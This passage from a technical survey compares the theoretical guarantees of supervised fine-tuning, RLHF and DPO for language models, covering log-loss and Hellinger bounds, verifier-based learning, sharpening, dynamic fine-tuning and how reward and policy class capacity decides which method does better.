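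The paper checked its model of the data by measuring features in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The average cosine similarity between a statement and the mean of its group was 0.956, which corresponds to $\kappa\approx22$. The exponential is then below $e^{-16{,}000}$, far lower than any real model's error rate. The high similarity may mostly come from a direction that all the statements share, so the two groups could still be too close together for the theorem to apply. In tests with flipped labels, accuracy declined at different rates on different datasets, which fits the theory's general prediction.

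### Which bounds could a developer compute?

| Bound | What it requires | Usable for a large model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, sampling, held-out prompts | Scores on those prompts | Yes |
| The same, training prompts | Distributions over the weights | No, far too large |
| KL clipping | Log ratios of the policy's responses | As an estimate |
| Reward shift | True reward and coverage | No |
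| Li and colleagues | Known linear true reward | No |
| Im and Li, clean labels | Narrow, separate clusters | No, far too large |
| Im and Li, noisy labels | Group geometry and unspecified constants | No |

Even the coverage factor in the reward-shift term is hard to estimate, although developers can calculate log ratios. Suppose the reward model's data came from the reference policy, and the trained policy gives the 100-token response once in 100,000 attempts. The coverage measure is then about 11 billion, but 40,000 rollouts have a 67% chance of missing that response.

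A developer can avoid the reward-shift term by asking people to compare the finished policy's answers with the reference policy's on new prompts. With one comparison on each of 2,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true win rate within 0.03 of the measured one, with 95% confidence. The bound needs no assumptions about coverage or features, but it applies only to that policy and to prompts from the same distribution. Developers can't use it to predict before training which method will generalise better.

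## What does theory guarantee for supervised fine-tuning, and when is RLHF provably better?

A developer needs a guarantee for each method to predict before training which will do better. The SFT guarantee is much simpler than any available for RLHF. It limits how far the trained policy can be from the demonstrators, however good or bad they are.

### The log-loss bound

Let $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ be the demonstrators' policy, and let $n$ be the number of demonstrations. The natural measure of distance here is the squared Hellinger distance,

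$$D_{\text{Hel}}^2(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{\pi(y\mid x)}-\sqrt{\pi'(y\mid x)}\Big)^2,$$

which runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies that never give the same response. If a class of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies contains $\pi_{\text{demo}}$, then the SFT policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_{\text{Hel}}^2(\hat\pi,\pi_{\text{demo}})\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

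Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, build their analysis on this bound, which comes from the classical theory of maximum likelihood. The proof is short:

1. Take a candidate $\pi$ at squared distance $D^2$ from the demonstrators. Compare the likelihood of the data under $\pi$ with its likelihood under $\pi_{\text{demo}}$. The square root of this ratio averages $(1-D^2/2)^n$ over possible datasets, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$.
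2. By Markov's inequality, the chance that $\pi$ fits the data at least as well as $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is also at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$.
3. If $D^2$ exceeds the bound, this chance is below $\delta/|\Pi|$. Adding up over all candidates, the chance that any policy so far away fits best is below $\delta$.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies' values differ by at most $D_{\text{Hel}}$. With a million candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations, $D_{\text{Hel}}^2$ is at most 0.0026, so the SFT policy's value is at most 0.051 below the demonstrators'.

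The loss is far smaller if the demonstrators always give a best response. Every response they never give adds its full probability under $\hat\pi$ to $D_{\text{Hel}}^2$, so the SFT policy makes mistakes at most 0.26% of the time. The error then falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. A fallible demonstrator is harder to copy because the learner has to estimate how often they fail. It takes on the order of 10,000 examples to distinguish a demonstrator who is right 51% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time, but about 100 to distinguish 99% from 100%.

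Foster and colleagues prove a bound that covers both cases. Its slow $1/\sqrt n$ term is proportional to the standard deviation of the demonstrators' reward, so variety in wording increases that term only if some wordings receive higher reward than others.

A class of a million candidate policies is tiny, as it was for reward models. For policies that are linear in $d$ known features, $D_{\text{Hel}}^2$ is of order $d/n$ up to logarithms. With $d=4096$ and $n=13{,}000$ demonstrations, $d/n$ is about 0.32, which allows a loss of up to 0.56.

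### Long responses

A standard worry about imitation is that errors compound. If a model gets 0.1% of tokens wrong when it continues the demonstrators' text, it may make an error in most 1,000-token responses. After the first error, the text is unlike its training data, so it may go wrong again. The older analysis therefore bounded the loss in reward by the token error rate times the response length $H$ times the range $R$ of the total reward. If every token can earn reward, $R$ also grows with $H$, and the bound grows as $H^2$.

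Foster and colleagues remove the extra factor of $H$. The token log-losses sum to the negative log-probability of the whole response, so SFT is maximum likelihood over whole responses. The bound above therefore applies directly, and the response length doesn't appear in it.

Their argument also explains why SFT has no equivalent of the drift term in RLHF. Suppose a demonstrator always answers a prompt in the same way. The model's text is identical to the demonstrator's until the model first departs from it, so the probability that the model departs at some point is the same whether we follow the model's text or the demonstrator's. We can therefore measure this probability on the demonstrator's text, which is already in the training data.

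The guarantee is independent of response length only if the total reward has a fixed range, as it does when people judge a response as a whole, and the complexity of the policy class does not grow with length. Transformers meet this second condition because the same weights produce every token. If a model had a separate set of a million candidates for each of 100 positions, the bound on $D_{\text{Hel}}^2$ would rise from 0.0026 to 0.21.

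In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to the expert didn't grow with episode length. In text generation, the effect of length was small but less clear. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, asking the demonstrator to correct the model's own attempts can't improve the worst-case guarantee.

### When the model can't represent the demonstrator

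Everything so far assumes realisability, which is doubtful when experts know things that the model doesn't, or when a small model learns from a much larger one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) work out what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ never gives a token more than $W$ times the probability that a candidate gives it. Up to a constant, SFT then satisfies

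$$D_{\text{Hel}}^2(\hat\pi,\pi_{\text{demo}})\lesssim\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)+\log W\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{H\log W}{\delta}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\text{Hel}}^2(\pi,\pi_{\text{demo}}).$$

The last term doesn't shrink with more data. For 100-token responses with $W=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 14,000 times the squared distance of the best available policy. Training several models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with a more robust test removes the $1/\delta$ and reduces the factor to about 690.

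Minimising log-loss can select a bad model. Suppose the demonstrators give the polite reply 99% of the time and an unusual but equally good 100-token reply 1% of the time. The model class contains only A and B. Model A gives the polite reply 99.9% of the time but assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each token of the unusual reply. Model B gives each reply 1% of the time and otherwise writes nonsense.

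| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-loss | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrators | 0.011 | 1.78 |
| Good responses | 99.9% | 2% |

With enough data, SFT selects model B, because model A incurs a loss of 691 nats each time the unusual reply appears. Reinforcement learning with a correct reward would select model A, because it compares the models by the reward their outputs receive. This is a theoretical advantage of optimising a reward, but it depends on the reward being accurate on both models' outputs.

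Part of the weakness comes from scoring one token at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that learns this way must multiply the misspecification by a factor of order $H$ on some problems. The problems in their proof have a misspecification of only $2^{-H}$, so even the amplified error would be negligible for 100 tokens. But they also give examples for log-loss where the misspecification is at a more ordinary level and the error grows with $H$.

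The $\rho$-estimator keeps the factor constant by comparing pairs of policies on whole responses, using a bounded function instead of the logarithm, but it needs a min-max search that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for linear models can come close to a constant factor.

### SFT and RLHF side by side

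The SFT guarantee can be written relative to the best possible policy:

$$V(\pi_{\text{opt}})-V(\hat\pi_{\text{SFT}})\le\big[V(\pi_{\text{opt}})-V(\pi_{\text{demo}})\big]+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bracket is how far the demonstrators fall short of the best policy, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

For RLHF, let $\epsilon$ again be the RMS error in the predicted reward difference between two responses from the reference policy, and let $\sqrt{C_\pi}$ be the coverage measure of a policy $\pi$. The three-bracket argument from the section on policy drift, with the KL penalty included, gives for any target policy $\pi_c$

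$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\le\underbrace{\epsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi_c}}}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\epsilon\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{KL bias}}.$$

The RLHF bound doesn't depend on the demonstrators' performance, so RLHF can in principle do much better than they do. But the bound guarantees performance only relative to policies that the comparisons cover, and it has three error terms, while the SFT bound has one.

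Suppose responses are either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and RLHF starts from an SFT model that does exactly as well as its guarantee on every prompt. The target policy gives only that model's good responses, in the same relative proportions. A developer has 40,000 comparisons and a million candidate reward functions. The error for these numbers, calculated in an earlier section, is about 0.09. Let $\beta=0.05$, and suppose the trained policy has a coverage measure of 2.

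| | Fallible demonstrators | Expert demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators' good responses | 60% | 95% |
| Guaranteed value after SFT | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Reward error | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Drift | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| KL bias | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Guaranteed value after RLHF | 0.67 | 0.72 |

With fallible demonstrators, RLHF has the better guarantee, and no number of demonstrations would raise the SFT guarantee above 0.60. With expert demonstrators, the reward model's errors are larger than the remaining room for improvement, and RLHF's guaranteed value would be only 0.81 even if the trained policy didn't drift at all. The theorem therefore leaves open whether RLHF would make the model worse in this case.

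SFT's advantage is larger on tasks the original model can hardly do. If the model gives a good response once in 1,000 attempts, the target policy's coverage measure is about 32. The reward-error term alone is then 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The 80,000 responses in the comparisons would include only about 80 good ones. Demonstrations avoid this problem because they are all good responses.

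Reinforcement learning can also add little after strong training on demonstrations. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on demonstrations raised the average reward on hard tasks by 52 points, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it by another 0.2 points.

### Training with a verifier

Several papers make the stronger claim that every method that only imitates does worse than some method that uses rewards. The best known is *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, by Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025). It compares two learners with equal amounts of data. One learns from $n$ correct solutions by an expert. The other uses $n$ attempts by the base model, each labelled with its reward, to train a verifier, a model that predicts the reward. The verifier therefore learns from direct reward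 labels rather than comparisons.

Each response has a budget of $H$ tokens, and the reward is the number of tokens left when the model reaches a correct solution. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a correct solution at token 200 earns a reward of 800.

The result requires the base model to be heterogeneous, meaning that its solutions differ widely in how quickly they succeed. The model must also be anti-concentrated, meaning that on every problem it does better than its own average by a certain margin with at least some fixed probability $c_0$.

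Heterogeneity makes an expert hard to imitate for the same reason that fallibility does. Suppose an expert finishes at token 200 half the time and at token 800 the other half. A learner that underestimates the share of fast solutions by one percentage point loses 6 points of reward. With $n$ demonstrations, such errors are of order $1/\sqrt n$, so in the worst case any imitator loses on the order of $H/\sqrt n$ relative to the expert.

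A learner with a verifier doesn't need to know the expert's proportions. It can look for fast solutions directly, and Setlur and colleagues bound its loss relative to the best expert near the base model by a constant times

$$\frac{H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{c_0\,n},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the advantage of verification grows as $\sqrt H$.

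The constants matter for realistic amounts of data. With a million reward functions, $\delta=0.05$ and $c_0=0.1$, the bound is $168H/n$. If the constants omitted from the theorems equal 1, this is smaller than $H/\sqrt n$ only with more than about 28,000 labelled attempts.

Noise is the bigger obstacle to applying this result to RLHF. The theorem assumes exact labels, so a single contradiction rules out a wrong reward function, and the verifier's error falls as $1/n$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators sometimes prefer the worse response, and the RMS error of a learned reward falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. The same proof would then give no faster rate for reward-based learning than for imitation. The result therefore supports training on verifiable rewards, as in mathematics or code, much more strongly than training on human preferences.

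The theorem also implies little about uniformly good demonstrations, because if every expert solution is equally fast, the expert's heterogeneity is zero and the lower bound disappears.

Setlur and colleagues tested the prediction on a puzzle in which a correct response must contain a hidden five-token sequence that depends on the prompt. Using GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, they compared SFT on correct samples with reinforcement learning against a trained verifier. The advantage of reinforcement learning grew as they increased the data and the token budget together. In mathematics experiments with Llama models, imitation did worse when they made the base model more heterogeneous.

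### Many correct answers

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, find a different weakness in SFT. A mathematics problem may have millions of valid written solutions, and which one a person writes depends on habits that may be much harder to model than what makes a solution correct. They therefore assume that the true reward belongs to a small class $\mathcal R$, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. The learner sees only correct answers, never a reward.

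If the demonstrator's policy belonged to a small class, no method could do substantially better than maximum likelihood. But if we assume only that the reward belongs to a small class, maximum likelihood can fail completely. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards, one under which only 0 is correct and one under which both answers are. The demonstrator always answers 0, and maximum likelihood chooses among all policies that give only correct answers under at least one candidate reward. One such policy answers 0 on the training prompts and 1 everywhere else. It fits the data perfectly, so maximum likelihood may select it, but if only 0 is correct, it is wrong on nearly every new prompt.

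Restricting the class to one policy per reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is a single prompt, and each candidate policy picks uniformly among the answers its reward counts as correct. The true reward accepts 11 answers, a rival accepts 10, and the only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. The rival's policy gives that answer 10% of the time, and the true reward's policy gives it 9% of the time. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the rival's policy, which is right only 10% of the time, however much data there is.

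Joshi and colleagues give a learner that succeeds with the same demonstrations. It starts with equal weight on every candidate reward and repeats four steps:

1. It reads a prompt and picks the answer with the most support, counting the weight of every reward that accepts it.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and removes every reward that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer.
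4. It moves on to the next prompt without ever finding out whether its answer was correct.

The total weight never increases, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's. But the weight of the true reward doubles with every mistake. The learner can therefore make at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, or 19 with a million candidates. In the example with two answers it never makes any, since both rewards accept 0. For new prompts the guaranteed error rate is

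$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal R|+12\log(2/\delta)}{n},$$

which is about 2% for a million candidates and 13,000 demonstrations, however many answers are correct.

This result shows that maximum likelihood can fail to use some of the information in the demonstrations, and that a learner can recover it by assigning weights to possible reward functions. Because this learner uses no comparisons, the result doesn't show that RLHF is better than SFT. The learner also isn't practical for language models, because it keeps a weight for every reward function and searches over every possible answer.

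The failure of likelihood also depends on a poor choice of policy class. In the example with a single prompt, a real language model would learn to give the demonstrated answer. In the example with two answers, nothing in the setup favours answering 0 on new prompts, but a pretrained network would probably keep answering 0. The theorem shows that likelihood alone doesn't guarantee this, so if SFT works in such cases, it is because of how the network generalises.

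### SFT on filtered samples

The line between SFT and RLHF also blurs when a developer generates many responses, keeps the best and fine-tunes on those. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, compare this procedure with an RLHF-style one. The reward in both is the base model's own log-probability for a response, so it requires no human feedback and doesn't need to be learned. The aim, which they call sharpening, is to train a model that nearly always gives the base model's most likely response.

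Finding that response is hard because there are far too many possibilities to check, although the model can easily compute the probability of any one of them. The cost therefore depends on how often the response turns up in sampling. Let $C_{\text{cov}}$ be the average of 1 divided by its probability. To succeed on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts, SFT on the best of $N$ samples needs a total number of samples of order

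$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2},$$

if a fixed probability above one half for the top response is good enough. With $C_{\text{cov}}=100$, a million candidate policies and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 140,000 samples, leaving out constants. Huang and colleagues prove that no method that draws a fixed number of samples per prompt can do much better in the worst case. Drawing more samples for harder prompts improves the $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$.

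The RLHF-style method fits differences in the known reward with a loss similar to DPO's. Its guarantee requires good coverage from every policy in the class and a margin between the probabilities of the most likely response and the runner-up. If the most likely response is only 10% more likely than the runner-up, their rewards are almost equal, and the guarantee requires about 100 times as many samples as with a margin of 100%. Filtering doesn't need a margin, because it selects the better response as soon as both appear among the samples, however small the difference in reward.

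This compares only upper bounds, and Huang and colleagues say that the one for RLHF may be pessimistic. They also show that RLHF can have an advantage if it uses an online algorithm that rewards the policy for trying unfamiliar responses. The number of samples this algorithm needs depends on the structure of the policy class instead of $C_{\text{cov}}$. If a top response has a probability of one in a billion, filtering would need about a billion samples to find it, but exploration may find it sooner if responses have enough in common for the learner to generalise between them. Standard two-stage RLHF does not explore in this way.

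### Theorems and arguments from 2026

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, prove how SFT compares with reinforcement learning from a verifiable reward, including on new kinds of problem. They analyse how a shallow transformer changes during training. Their main assumption is that the solutions in the SFT data use a few common methods and many rare ones. Both SFT and reinforcement learning reach high accuracy on problems like those in training. On problems of a different kind, SFT does worse than reinforcement learning if its data cover too few methods, but can match it once the data cover enough.

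This is consistent with the log-loss bound. A method used in one of every 10,000 demonstrations appears about once in a dataset of 13,000. Failing to learn it lowers performance by at most 0.0001 on prompts from the same distribution, so the bound hardly depends on it. But it could be the only method that works on some new type of problem. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, reinforcement learning lost its advantage when SFT trained on an equal number of sampled solutions. The theorem therefore concerns data coverage more than the choice of loss.

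*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning needs much less capacity than SFT because the model has less information to absorb. A 100-token demonstration may contain 100 bits or more, most of them about wording, and SFT trains the model to fit all of them. A reward of 0 or 1 contains at most one bit per response, all of it relevant to the task. Over repeated samples, the effects of reward-relevant features add up, while irrelevant variation cancels out.

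This argument isn't a theorem, but it would tighten the bounds. Thirteen parameters of 32 bits each allow at most $2^{416}$ different policies. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average reward on 10,000 training prompts would then be within about 0.12 of the true value for all these policies at once. A similar guarantee in the previous section required hundreds of millions of prompts because millions of weights could change.

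*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same effect. It combines PAC-Bayes bounds with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small number of added weights. As the title indicates, the resulting bounds are small enough to be informative. They cover new prompts from the training distribution. If the reward were learned, the reward-shift term would return.

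### The SFT gradient as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, offer an explanation of a different type, based on the training updates. (They are not the group behind the privacy results in an earlier section.) Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. For a demonstration $y^*$, the SFT update can take the same form:

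$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ acts as a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. The factor $1/\pi$ is a weight that grows as the demonstration becomes less likely under the policy. If the policy produces the demonstration with probability 0.001, one sample in 1,000 matches it on average, and that sample gets a weight of 1,000.

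Wu and colleagues argue that these weights make training unstable and cause the model to overfit rare demonstrations. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient.

The identity is exact, but it doesn't show that SFT generalises badly, because it describes the update on one training example and doesn't involve sample size or new prompts. The large weights are also less of a concern because SFT never samples from the policy to compute its gradient, and the weight of 1,000 exactly cancels the 1-in-1,000 chance of drawing the response. At the output layer, the SFT gradient for one token has a length of at most $\sqrt2$, however unlikely the token was.

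Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, DFT maximises the average probability of the demonstrated token instead of its log-probability. Suppose demonstrators answer a one-token question correctly 60% of the time and all make the same mistake otherwise. With enough data, SFT gives the correct answer 60% of the time. A fully trained DFT model would be correct every time, because always giving the most common answer maximises the average probability of the demonstrated token. If the demonstrators were correct only 40% of the time, it would be wrong every time. DFT therefore produces a kind of sharpening but loses the guarantee of matching the demonstrators. It also learns slowly from surprising tokens, since a token with probability 0.001 produces an update 1,000 times smaller than under SFT.

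The experimental gains are large. Wu and colleagues trained models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |

These tests sampled responses at a temperature of 1, drawing each token with the probability the model gives it. A model that spreads its probability over many continuations does worse under this setting than one that concentrates it, so some of the improvement may come from sharpening rather than better mathematics. Comparing the models when each always gives its most likely token would help to separate the two. Even so, the results show that training with the ordinary SFT loss can leave much of the information in a set of demonstrations unused, as Joshi and colleagues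 also prove in their own setting.

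## How does model capacity decide between RLHF and DPO?

The learner that Joshi and colleagues describe beats maximum likelihood because it searches over possible rewards instead of possible policies. The same choice arises with comparison data, since RLHF searches over rewards first and DPO searches over policies directly. Which works better depends on what the reward model and the policy can each represent, and on how much data each needs to find the right function.

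### When RLHF and DPO give the same policy

Every policy $\pi$ has an implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which DPO fits to the comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions if the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class. Their version with a reference policy also assumes that the policy class contains the best-fitting policy of all. Shi and colleagues show that matching classes are enough. The argument has three steps:

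1. The reward model's loss and the DPO loss are the same function of reward differences. Minimised over the same set of rewards, they select the same one, the implicit reward of the DPO policy $\hat\pi$.
2. RLHF then looks for the policy that is optimal for this reward. The closed form gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which is $\hat\pi$ itself.
3. Since $\hat\pi$ is in the policy class, RLHF returns it.

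In the email example, suppose three of four annotators prefer the polite reply. Both methods fit a reward difference of $\log3\approx1.1$, and with $\beta=0.5$ both give the polite reply 79% of the time. They would still agree with each other if there were four million annotators, or if the Bradley-Terry model were wrong. This agreement mainly requires matching reward and policy classes, the same $\beta$ and exact optimisation at every stage.

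Swamy and colleagues add an argument from information theory. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on a dataset can increase the information it contains about anything else. The reward model is computed from the comparisons, and it then scores the responses sampled during reinforcement learning. Neither step adds information about what people prefer, so RLHF can at best preserve the information DPO already has. The inequality only limits how much information is available, though, and doesn't guarantee that a particular network uses it well.

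A similar equivalence holds for demonstrations. SPIN treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with a response from the current policy. With a linear loss, SPIN has the same expected gradient as SFT, because the gradient of $\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. This result requires no assumption about model classes.

### Counting dimensions

Nika and colleagues compare the methods when the classes differ in size. Rewards are linear in $d_R$ known features, and policies are loglinear in $d_P$ features, which means that $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the unregularised gaps are

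$$G(\hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\approx\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+D(\hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}}),\qquad G(\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}})\approx\Lambda_P\,\frac{d_P}{\beta n}+D(\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}}).$$

The term $D$ is the KL bias, $G-G_\beta$, which is at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The factors $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ measure coverage. Each is roughly one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of feature differences in the data.

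Lowering $\beta$ can make RLHF's bias arbitrarily small, but in DPO it also increases the estimation term, which has $\beta$ in its denominator. Nika and colleagues therefore recommend $\beta\approx\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes DPO's estimation term $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ as well. With $d_R=100$, $d_P=10{,}000$ and a million comparisons, the estimation terms are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO if both coverage factors are 1. The recommended $\beta$ is then 0.1, and DPO's bias could add another 0.23 if the best policy is 2.3 nats from the reference.

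The coverage factors can't be 1, though. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most $4/d$ and $\Lambda$ is at least about $\sqrt d/2$. This gives 5 for the reward and 50 for the policy, which raises the estimation terms to 0.05 and 5. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the DPO bound is useless, while the RLHF bound is still informative.

If the two sets of features are the same and the limits on the weights match, the equivalence theorem applies, and RLHF and DPO return the same policy at the same $\beta$. This casts doubt on another conclusion by Nika and colleagues, that DPO seems to do better than RLHF when $d_R=d_P$ and the dataset is large, because $1/n$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The difference in rates must then come from the analysis. Zhao and colleagues later proved that RLHF can also achieve a regularised gap of order $1/(\beta n)$.

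The dependence on dimension is more informative. The DPO theorem requires policy features that can express every reward the reward features can, so $d_P$ is normally at least as large as $d_R$. Nika and colleagues think the two dimensions may be similar for single answers. They expect a larger difference in multi-step problems, and extend their bounds to those where each action has a predictable result.

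Their results favour DPO when the reward class is misspecified. If the best linear reward is wrong by up to $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, the RLHF bound gains a term of $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ that more data can't remove. The corresponding term for DPO is at most proportional to $\beta$, which developers can lower as the dataset grows. For example, $\epsilon_{\text{app}}=0.05$ adds 0.1 to the RLHF bound. With the recommended $\beta$, a divergence of 1 nat and a proportionality constant of 1, DPO's extra term is also 0.1 at a million comparisons but falls to 0.01 at 100 million.

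However, lowering $\beta$ makes DPO slower to train. The bound on its error shrinks by a factor of $1-\beta/n$ per gradient descent step, compared with $1-1/n$ for the reward model, so at $\beta=0.1$ DPO needs ten times as many steps.

### Which class contains the truth?

Shi and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so any difference between RLHF and DPO comes from what their model classes can represent. They measure each method by its regularised value $V_\beta$.

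The paper's main example has three responses. A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. C's features are exactly halfway between those of A and B, so any linear model must score C halfway between them. For instance, if the only feature is formality, A and B could be a formal apology and a friendly one that both work, and C an awkward mixture of the two that doesn't work.

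The annotators prefer A to C and B to C 73% of the time, and are evenly split between A and B. A linear model that scores A above C must score B below C by the same amount. The best fit therefore scores all three equally, so DPO with a loglinear policy never moves from the reference policy. RLHF with an unrestricted reward model learns to score C below A and B. It then searches for the best loglinear policy, which produces A more than 99.99% of the time and almost never produces B.

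The table shows the regularised values in this example at $\beta=0.1$, with the general result for each combination.

| Reward class | Policy class | RLHF | DPO | In general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 0.96 | 0.96 | Both are optimal |
| Unrestricted | Loglinear | 0.89 | 0.67 | RLHF is at least as good |
| Linear | Unrestricted | 0.67 | 0.96 | DPO is at least as good |
| Linear | Loglinear | 0.67 | 0.67 | Equal if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

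A restricted policy class favours RLHF, and a restricted reward class favours DPO. If both are restricted in different ways, the result depends largely on luck. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly ranks B last. RLHF still wins by 0.73 to 0.67, because ranking A first happens to move the policy away from C. In another example, RLHF loses by only about 0.000005, even though its reward class is larger than the set of implicit rewards. The examples show that such results are possible, but not that they are typical.

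The result of a misspecified method also depends on how often people compare each pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO as finding the implicit reward whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by its frequency in the data. In the three-response example, if people compare A with C three times as often as the other pairs, DPO's policy gives A 90% of the time and C only 9%. The policy's value rises from 0.67 to 0.84, although the annotators' preferences are the same. A reward model that can represent the true reward fits every pair at once, so this imbalance doesn't affect it.

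#### Online DPO

Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't necessarily help DPO when the policy class is restricted. Shi and colleagues give A, B and C rewards of 12, 12 and 0, set $\beta=1$, and limit how far the loglinear policy can favour A over B. RLHF reaches a value of 9.9, while DPO stays at the reference policy, which has a value of 8. Online DPO also stays there, even with PILAF, which samples pairs so that the DPO gradient approximates the gradient of the true objective. That approximation is good only when the implicit reward is already nearly right, which the limit on the policy prevents here.

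If both classes are misspecified in the same way, online DPO can outperform RLHF and ordinary DPO. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the same features, RLHF and ordinary DPO give A 59% of the time and reach a value of 15.6, while online DPO gives A 87% of the time and reaches 20.3. Online DPO benefits from extra information as well as from its method, because its fresh labels come from the true reward, while RLHF uses only comparisons between reference responses.

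#### Tests on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large on a dataset about harmful requests. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as $r^*$. RLHF used this same model as its strong reward model. For the weak one, they trained only the last block and output layer of a copy of the SFT model. For a weak policy, they froze the first half of the network.

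RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward model was strong and the policy was weak, and worse when the reward model was weak and the policy was strong. It also did worse when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model. When both were strong, RLHF pulled ahead as the reward scale increased. Large reward differences make win rates close to 0 or 1, where the DPO loss approximates the true objective poorly.

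The results match the theory, but capacity wasn't the only difference between the methods. Online DPO trained throughout on its own responses, labelled using the true reward, even when RLHF had to rely on the weak reward model. A developer with a fixed set of human comparisons can't give DPO that advantage.

### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so neither has an obvious advantage in size. But they have to learn different functions, because a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists.

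Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy one token at a time. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, and let $a$ be the next token. Then

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. For earlier tokens it is

$$q^*(s,a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{q^*(s',a')/\beta}\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding $a$. This is a value function, a summary of how well the response is likely to turn out from here. It mixes the reward with the habits of the reference policy.

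Suppose a polite email has a reward of 1 and a curt one 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The reference policy writes a polite email 60% of the time if it starts with "Sorry" and 10% of the time if it starts with "I". The value function is then 0.79 for "Sorry" and 0.25 for "I". The two words differ in value only because of how the reference policy continues them. If those probabilities changed, both values would change, but the reward would stay the same. DPO has to learn these values for every possible beginning of every response.

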